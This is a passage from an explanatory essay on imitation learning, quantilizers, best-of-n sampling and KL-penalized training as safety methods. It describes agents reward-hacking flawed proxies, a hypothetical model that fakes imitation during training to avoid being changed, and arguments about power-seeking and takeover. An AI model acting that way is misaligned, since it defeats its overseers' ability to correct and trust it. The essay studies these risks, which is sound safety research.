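Another way to limit compounding errors is to compare where the two policies end up. Ho and Ermon (2016) take this approach in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, usually shortened to GAIL. They use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s \text{ and } a_t = a \text{ under } \pi).$$

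Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a system that matches the expert's measure perfectly has also copied the expert's policy.

GAIL estimates the mismatch with a discriminator, a second network that looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the expert. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the contest as

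$$\min_\pi \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and GAIL also gives the imitator a bonus for randomness. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart while the policy learns to fool it. Apart from the bonus, this minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes. If the measures match, the best discriminator can only answer 50% everywhere.

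A car trained this way would score badly whenever it was near the verge, because the expert is almost never there. It could therefore learn to steer back without being shown how. However, the system has to practise, in the world or in a simulator, while its reward keeps changing. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) describe this kind of adversarial training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their alternative starts with behaviour cloning and derives a fixed reward from the cloned policy. The reward is zero outside the demonstrated states, which encourages the system to return to them.

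### The two directions of KL

If an imitator can copy the reference exactly, both directions of KL reach zero at the same policy. The direction matters when the imitator can't. Suppose drivers who meet an obstacle swerve left 49.5% of the time, swerve right 49.5%, and hit it 1%. Suppose also that the imitator is too simple to represent two separate peaks, so it must either spread its choices evenly or commit to one side.

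| Imitator | Left | Straight on | Right | KL(reference‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Commits to the left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

In one example, half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, but the imitator must either always go left or choose evenly among left, right and straight ahead. Behaviour cloning uses forward KL, KL(reference‖imitator), which heavily penalizes the imitator for neglecting anything the reference often does. It therefore favours the even spread, which hits the obstacle a third of the time. The usual penalty for leaving a reference policy is reverse KL, KL(imitator‖reference), which penalizes the imitator for doing what the reference rarely does. It favours always going left, though this loses half of the drivers' normal behaviour.

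Forward KL also gives only a small penalty for occasional acts that the reference would never commit. If a model gives such an act a 1% chance at each step and otherwise copies the reference perfectly, its forward KL is only about 0.01 nats per step, but over 100 steps it has a 63% chance of committing the act at least once. Its reverse KL would be infinite. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make a similar point about language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Training on human text teaches a model to give a high probability to everything people say, but the model may also produce text that no person would write.

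### On-policy distillation

Since 2025, much research on training language models has used the reverse direction to copy a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) expresses the score as a reward:

$$r_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_S(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}).$$

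Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student, $y_t$ is the token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the student gave the token a probability of 20% and the teacher 40%, the reward is 0.69. If the teacher instead gave it 5%, the reward is −1.39.

Although training maximizes this reward, the goal is still to match the teacher. The average reward at each position is the negative of the reverse KL, so its maximum is zero, reached only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that favors the teacher's preferred tokens more strongly than the teacher does gets a lower average reward.

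The student also learns in situations it reaches itself, as with DAgger. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says this makes the method more robust than training on a fixed set of answers, and that feedback on every token makes learning more efficient than a single reward for the outcome. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that the objective doesn't penalize a student for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives, which is the same behaviour as committing to one side of the obstacle.

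The teacher's scores are useful only if they remain reliable on text the student wrote. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's answer goes on. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a reward that researchers have to check for reliability on the student's own answers. A teacher that has never seen a certain kind of mistake may give unreliable scores to the text that follows it.

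With several teachers, the direction of KL also determines how their probabilities combine. Minimizing the average forward KL gives the ordinary average. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that reverse KL gives a geometric mean over whole answers. If one of two equally weighted teachers gives an answer a 50% chance and the other gives it 0.5%, the ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean is 5% before rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1. Reverse KL therefore favours answers to which every teacher gives a reasonable probability.

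### Which typical human?

"Act like a typical human" could mean several things. A system could average people's actions, but if some drivers steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the average is to drive straight into it. The system could instead do whatever people most often do, or choose actions at random with the same frequencies as people. It could also copy only people who are good at the task.

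Chess shows how much the choice matters, because millions of recorded games include the players' skill ratings. The 2020 Maia project trained nine neural networks on online games, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, to predict the move a player at that level would make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the models it lists had best accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. Versions of the engine Stockfish, which searches for winning moves, matched human moves 33–41% of the time, and a second engine, Leela, reached at most 46%.

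Weakening a maximizer didn't make it play more like a human. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it easier to beat, but the strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. Adding a small amount of search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Later models cover all skill levels in a single network. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2's objective is to match play at a given level, including the mistakes. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) report that the model averaged 53.25% on their own test, against 51.39% for the best of the original models. Its predictions were also more consistent across levels. In 27% of sampled positions, its probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original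 Maia.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares Maia-3 with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. One of those earlier systems, Allie, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text.

| System | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
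| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Strong players are easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) used a different set of games and found that the largest Maia-3 model predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900–1200 and 61.2% of moves by players rated 2500–2800.

A perfect imitator wouldn't score 100% on these tests. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, a system that always predicts the more popular move is right 60% of the time. A system that draws its moves in the same proportions would copy the group more faithfully, but it would match a given player's move only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The tests therefore measure how well a system predicts the most likely act.

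A model that always chooses the most likely move can also play better than anyone in its data. If three players each find the best move in two out of three positions, and each errs in a different position, the majority's move is always the best one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a random draw from an evenly weighted mix of experts can't do better on average than the best of them, but that nearly always choosing the most likely option sometimes can. Their models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they nearly always played their most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the data.

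Copying most moves correctly doesn't guarantee the same results, because a few blunders that a real expert wouldn't make can decide an expert-level game. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports on thousands of online games between people and versions of Allie, a chess model that predicts human moves. One version drew its moves at random from Allie's predictions for a player of its opponent's rating. It performed at a level of 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. A version that also searched ahead, for longer where a person would think for longer, reached 2528 against the stronger players. The two versions matched human moves almost equally often, at 55.7% and 55.9%.

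Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human reference, calling for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This excludes the tired, drunk and reckless drivers that a random sample of the population would include. The standard sets a minimum level of safety and doesn't require vehicles to match anyone's actions, so a car may be safer than the standard and may drive quite differently from a person. A developer could use imitation to help meet it, but would have to choose the demonstrators carefully and test the result separately.

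### The safety case

Imitation is attractive for safety mainly because a perfect copy of a person has nothing to gain by acquiring more resources, or by checking its work for the thousandth time, unless the person would do so too. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says a "copycat" AI is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." He calls this protection simple, robust and easy to understand, but goes on to argue that it fails.

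*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a strong version of the safety case for imitation. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training an advanced imitator to be indistinguishable from people should make it less likely to behave this way.

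One reader of Cohen and Hutter replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that people may have lacked the ability to take over the world rather than the desire. If so, we can infer little from history about what a faithful copy would do with much greater power. Another reader pointed out that some extremists do want mass death, so the outcome depends on whom the system copies. A defender of the paper answered that the most powerful models learn from very large numbers of people, almost none of whom would cause extinction. That argument is weaker for lesser harms, because people are dishonest, cruel and careless often enough that an accurate copy would be too.

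The objective also gives little guidance in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Behaviour cloning averages the mismatch over the situations the reference faced, so any other situation has no weight. A system that is much faster than people, or has different tools, may face many such situations. Some proposed imitators would ask a person for help when they are uncertain.

Adversarial methods such as GAIL add a different risk, because the discriminator is itself a learned score. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes an older, related method in which one program learns to distinguish the expert from the policies found so far, and another searches for a policy that the first will label as the expert. The search may find behaviour that no person would produce but that the discriminator labels as human. Retraining the discriminator on this behaviour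 can correct the error, but only if it learns to distinguish the behaviour from a human's. Hubinger and colleagues warn that simply maximizing a discriminator's confidence could be "quite adversarial", and recommend limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point.

### When a system can't copy exactly

Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that an advanced system will imitate people well. Christiano objects in *Against mimicry* that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine may be unable to match people closely in any rich domain, even if it surpasses them in many ways.

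The essay gives a hypothetical example in which a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot can best match the person's behaviour by failing every time.

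If the robot always fails, the reverse KL divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite. Suppose instead that the person stacks slowly in one try out of a thousand. The policy that minimizes reverse KL then fails and stacks slowly in the same proportions as the person, 50 to 1, so the robot still fails about 98% of the time. Forward KL doesn't help either. It is infinite for every policy available to the robot, because none of them ever stacks the blocks quickly.

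Designers could solve the problem in this example by comparing only the outcomes. The robot would then match the person perfectly by leaving the blocks stacked 95% of the time, at any speed. But the designers would first have to decide that success matters and speed doesn't, which already specifies much of what they value. If they leave out something important, such as damage to the table, the robot can damage the table and still satisfy the objective.

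Christiano concludes that it is sensible to fall back on maximization, for example by training the system to get high ratings for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. This brings back a score that the system could exploit. Christiano also suggests letting the person giving demonstrations use an AI tool, so that the reference's abilities are closer to the machine's. In Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, Christiano expects that imitation methods may simply stop working as systems grow more capable, and that developers would then replace or supplement them.

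Hubinger and colleagues share the concern about capability because they see no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies. They propose training a model to predict the world, then asking it what people would produce under some condition, such as having had more time to work on a problem. The answer could be better than anything in the data and still be something people could have written. They think this could be as safe as imitation, as long as the model really is predicting people.

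### Whether predicting an agent produces one

To predict people who plan, a model may need to do some planning itself. According to Cohen and Hutter, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the model's planner could find that taking control of humanity is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is limited and somewhat lazy, so predicting it doesn't require a planner that would do anything to reach its goals. They add that a plan computed inside the model is only an intermediate result. Another part of the system would have to carry it out for it to affect the world, and the argument includes no reason to expect that.

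David Krueger has suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler description. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to account for all its data, which include plenty of clearly suboptimal human behaviour. A rule that switched to perfect optimization in a few contexts would be more complicated than one that predicted human behaviour in every context.

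A harder case is a model that has its own goal, imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and then behaves differently once in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model would still need a component that predicts people accurately. The part with the hidden goal would add nothing to accuracy in training, since all it could usefully do is approve that component's predictions. Training would therefore tend to repurpose that part. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on how thoroughly training removes parts that don't help.

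Hubinger and colleagues also worry about accurate predictors. If a model predicts that an AI wrote the text it is continuing, its best continuation is what that AI would write, and that AI may not be safe. They think further training on ordinary human data is mostly fine, but warn that training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict AIs, including itself. Cohen and Hutter are less concerned about a related case, in which a model continues a story about an AI that takes over the world. An accurate imitation of a human author would describe the takeover only vaguely, because the author doesn't know how to carry one out. This argument doesn't cover text written by an AI with that knowledge.

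## Choosing at random from the best part of a reference

A system that imitates people perfectly gets only their average results. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to do better. It ranks the actions a reference might take by a score and chooses at random from the top part of the list. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The design has an unusually simple guarantee, which weakens as the system becomes more selective.

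### The algorithm and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy reward and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the reference's probability. It then draws one of these at random, in the same proportions as the reference. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, it keeps enough of that action's probability to make up $q$. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer copies the reference, and as $q$ approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action that the reference ever takes.

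Actions above the cut become $1/q$ times as likely as they were, and no action gains more than that:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}.$$

Now give each action a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]}{q}.$$

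Choosing from the top 10% therefore raises the average hidden harm by at most a factor of ten. The bound also covers the probability of any particular disaster, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous. If the reference causes a disaster in one of every million choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes it in at most one of every 100,000.

In the three-action example, the exploit scores 10 but is worth −50, so its hidden cost is 60. The reference chooses it 0.1% of the time, which makes the reference's average hidden cost 0.001 × 60 = 0.06. The top tenth of the reference consists of the exploit (0.1%) and good work (9.9%), the same mix that earned 1.48 under a proxy threshold of 2.

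| $q$ | Chance of exploit | Average proxy reward | Average hidden cost | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 0.1% | 1.108 | 0.06 | 1.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.216 | 0.12 | 1.096 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.08 | 0.6 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.8 | 6 | −3.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | 60 | −50 |

The hidden cost reaches its limit in every row because the only harmful action also has the highest score. Once $q$ falls below about 0.055, the quantilizer does worse than simply copying the reference, even though its proxy reward keeps rising.

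The size of the scoring error makes no difference here. If the flaw awarded ten million points instead of ten, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would still exploit it 1% of the time and earn a true reward of 1.48, because the algorithm uses the scores only for sorting. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, a large enough error would outweigh the penalty. Errors that change the order do affect a quantilizer. If the exploit ranked below good work, a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ would do only good work, for a true reward of 2.

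### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem and its proof. Suppose designers know that hidden costs are never negative and that the reference's average hidden cost is at most $k$, but know nothing about which actions have those costs. If the largest factor by which another policy raises any action's probability is $t$, then that policy's average hidden cost is $t \times k$ in the worst case, where that action has all the hidden cost.

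The largest density ratio therefore determines the worst case. Among policies that keep every ratio at or below $t$, the one with the most proxy reward is a quantilizer with $q = 1/t$. It starts with the top-scoring actions and works down, giving each action $t$ times its reference probability until the total reaches 100%. A policy that sometimes takes actions the reference never takes has no guarantee, since such an action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the reference's average.

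One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general advice to stay near a safe policy, which developers of language models already follow. The commenter argues that one might as well quantilize if it is easy to name a policy known to be safe and hard to say anything about the costs.

The theorem guarantees a true reward of at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - k/q$, so a designer who knew $k$ could pick the best $q$. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar method, which divides $k$ by the hidden cost the designer will accept. With $k = 0.06$ and an acceptable cost of 0.6, this gives $q = 0.1$. But they ask how anyone would estimate $k$. In the example, someone who checks a hundred of the reference's actions will probably see no exploit, put $k$ at zero, and conclude that the smallest possible $q$ is best. Demski and Garrabrant compare the acceptable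 risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is also stronger than it looks. It means that the proxy never undervalues anything. Suppose 99 of every 100 actions are worth one point more than their score, and the hundredth is worth 99 points less. The errors average out to zero, so the reference seems to have no hidden cost. If the bad action has the highest score, however, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes it every time. Carey extends the guarantee to proxies that undervalue actions by up to $b$ points:

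$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true reward}] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}.$$

With $b = 1$, $k = 0$ and $q = 0.01$, the last term is 99, which is exactly the loss in this case. If the proxy can err without limit in both directions, only an exact copy of the reference has any guarantee. If the proxy can undervalue actions without limit but overvalue them only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or copying, never from quantilizing.

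People do many useful things that nobody scores. For example, an automatic test may not reward readable code, so a system that imitates only the programs with the best test results could lose that readability.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train one is an open problem. A similar method, best-of-$n$ sampling, is easy to build. It draws $n$ answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

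The similarity shows up in the density ratio. Let $F$ be the share of the reference's answers that score below a given answer, and assume no ties. The answer wins if all $n-1$ others score lower, which has probability $F^{n-1}$, and it could be any one of the $n$ draws. So its density ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = n F^{n-1} \le n.$$

The best of ten answers thus has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, at most ten times the reference's hidden cost. To get the KL divergence, average the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. The average of $\ln F$ for a winner is $-1/n$, so

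$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln F] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to about 1.40 nats for $n = 10$ and 3.62 for $n = 100$, and ties can only lower it. The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is further from the reference than the $n = 10$ case, at $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, because it makes everything it keeps exactly ten times as likely.

Best-of-n can still select an action from outside the top tenth of the reference. With ten draws, this happens about 35% of the time. In the three-action example, the best of ten is ordinary work 34.9% of the time, good work 64.1% and the exploit 1.0%, for a true reward of 1.13. The quantilizer has almost the same chance of selecting the exploit but earns 1.48. With 100 draws, the exploit is chosen 9.5% of the time and the true reward falls to −2.95. The true reward peaks at 1.16, with seven draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language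 Models* (2025) studies such turning points, which it calls hacking thresholds, and ways to compute them.

Developers usually can't see the turning point, because they see only the proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is vulnerable when the scorer is accurate only on typical answers, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer looks unusual. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in models that control robots. With more candidates, the selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then fixed the number of candidates at 75 and, instead of always taking the top one, chose at random with weights favouring high scores. They tried four weightings on 60 cases, with ten repetitions. No single weighting was best for both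 completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

### Tests in games and small worlds

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a flawed proxy. In the first, a car must climb out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated hopping robot should stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far its ankle leans forward on average. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy is the ordinary score, and the true reward subtracts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

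The reference was a set of people's recorded games: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Carey sorted the recordings by proxy reward and used behaviour cloning on the best fraction $q$ of them, with $q$ as low as 0.01. Carey compared the resulting system with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizing agents exploited the flaw in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizers in every game. In the robot game, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation, but milder quantilizers hardly improved on imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

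Pinball is the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies, because its hidden term can only lower the true reward. Carey points out that the theorem assumes access to the full reference distribution and a perfect quantilizer, while the experiments had only recordings and an approximate copy. Small samples may have added to the problem, since the top 1% is about 38 recordings for the robot, 9 for the car and 4 for pinball.

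Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a different version that doesn't need human examples. Their agent explores a world in which a few places report a false reward. It lists every place where the observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most $m$ of the $N$ places are corrupt, and good places are plentiful enough that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all places clear the threshold. Then the agent lands on a corrupt place with probability at most $m/((1-\delta)N)$ and otherwise earns at least $\delta$, so its average true reward is at least

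$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$. If 0.1% of places are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly everything.

They also ran agents in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes reward but occasionally makes random moves. Its softmax version chooses at random but favours actions it expects to give more reward.

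| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did far better than Q-learning with two or four goal tiles, and its averages were about what an agent would get by picking at random among the goal and corrupt tiles. With two goals and one corrupt tile, such an agent should average two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6. Results varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing.

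Softmax also acts at random, but it failed. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example where one action leads to a good place and many others lead to a single corrupt place. An agent that picks a random action will probably end up in the corrupt place, while one that picks randomly between the two places picks the good one half the time. Randomness therefore helps only if the designer spreads it over options that don't share the same flaw.

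They also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of its score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

### Many choices in a row

The $1/q$ bound covers a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and the reference makes each of them 10% of the time. The reference causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If each of these moves has the highest score, a system that quantilizes every move separately with $q = 0.1$ causes the disaster every time. In general, $T$ independent choices can make a sequence $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it is under the reference. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the problems Taylor identified.

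One remedy is to quantilize whole plans. If a system draws complete ten-move plans from the reference and picks at random from the best tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, so the disaster happens at most once in a billion attempts. But this leaves much less room for improvement. To spread the same limit evenly over ten separate choices, the system would have to pick from the best 79% of moves each time ($q \approx 0.79$), which is close to plain imitation.

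The problem is also milder when one choice doesn't affect the cost of another. If a system serves ten unrelated customers, the hidden costs add up, and the total is at most $1/q$ times the reference's total. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, generalizes this case to step-by-step decision problems and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Quantilizing is then not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the result assumes that costs are independent, and a plan to cause harm through a series of innocent-looking steps would violate that assumption.

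### Hard tasks and the source of the reference

Quantilizers can only pick things that the reference might do, which is a problem for tasks that people almost never manage. Suppose a person trying to write down a cure for a disease would succeed once in a billion attempts. To succeed half the time, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of two in a billion. Its hidden cost could then be 500 million times the reference's, and any disaster that the reference causes two times in a billion could become certain.

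In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) argues that a single sample from a model that imitates good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Choosing from a smaller top fraction of the samples makes both more likely.

A quantilizer's usefulness depends on how much rarer disaster is than success in the reference. If people succeed once in a hundred attempts and cause a disaster once in ten million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may succeed nearly every time and cause a disaster at most once in 100,000 attempts. So the method suits tasks that people sometimes do very well. Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI describes as requiring low impact only within some restricted domain, so that the benefits can grow faster than the harms. Jermyn couldn't see how this would avoid the trade-off,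 since it appeared to lead to the same algorithm.

The calculation also assumes a safe reference distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where one would come from. The usual answer is a model trained on human behaviour, but then the guarantee is relative to the model, not to people. If the model gives a 1% chance to an action no person would take, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could take it every time without breaking the bound.

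### Prompting for better work instead

A developer can also get above-average work from a language model by asking for it, much as Hubinger and colleagues propose. Jermyn suggests prompting a model to continue a text by a good and extremely capable person who describes how to do the task. Quantilizing on top of that seems to add little, because selecting the best of a thousand answers means paying for all thousand, and the selection provides only about ten bits of information. Jermyn suspects that the money would be better spent on a larger model with more training.

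Jermyn also doesn't think the extra selection is especially safe. A model that imitates authors may occasionally imitate a brilliant biologist at their best, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Both could score very well, so a system that selects harder will pick such answers more often, and the score may not distinguish the biologist's answers from the deceptive AI's.

One reader objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize, not to make imitators safer. The same reader suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid drawing a thousand samples each time. Another proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training so that its standard of good work gradually improves. Jermyn wasn't reassured, because gradual changes could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. The factors also multiply across rounds, so training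 three times on the best tenth of the previous model's answers can make an answer a thousand times as likely as it was originally.

### Power-seeking and successors

Some researchers worry that almost any capable agent would try to gain power, because power helps with many goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this tendency doesn't require maximization. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. In general, if swapping the values of outcomes redirects an agent from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, most assignments of values favour the larger set. Power gives an agent more possible outcomes, so most goals favour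 gaining it.

The results extend to quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. In the Pac-Man case, such a quantilizer stays alive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments, whatever $q$ is. Selecting less strictly doesn't remove the tendency to stay alive, because the larger set of outcomes is already more likely under the reference.

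A reference based on people, by contrast, limits how often a quantilizer does things that people rarely do. If people in some job seize control of their employer's systems once in 100,000 cases, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in a thousand, whatever its goal. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so would be bizarre under its reference. The protection is weaker against common ways of gaining power, such as earning money or making useful friends.

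The same reasoning applies to Armstrong's objection that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if its reference rarely does. But if the reference is a machine learning engineer, building maximizers may be a routine part of the job.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds a successor. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* disputes the underlying view that a smart enough agent would always remove its own randomness, and describes a kind of agent that would want to keep it. Taylor's optimality theorem suggests why such an agent could exist. An agent that cares about its guaranteed result, and knows only the reference's average hidden cost, does best by quantilizing, so it would want its successor to quantilize too. This reasoning doesn't apply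 to an agent that simply trusts its proxy.

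## Maximizing a reward with a penalty for leaving the reference

Nobody has a standard way to train a quantilizer, so developers of language models usually use an anchored maximum instead, with KL divergence as the distance:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to control theory in the 2000s. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), Jaques and colleagues brought it to generative models in 2017 as "conservative fine-tuning". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used the same method in 2020 to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

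### The solution is a reweighted reference

The example with a capped reward already used the solution to this objective, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

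$$r(a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Dymetman gives this proof for a reward with an upper limit and a reference that gives every action nonzero probability.

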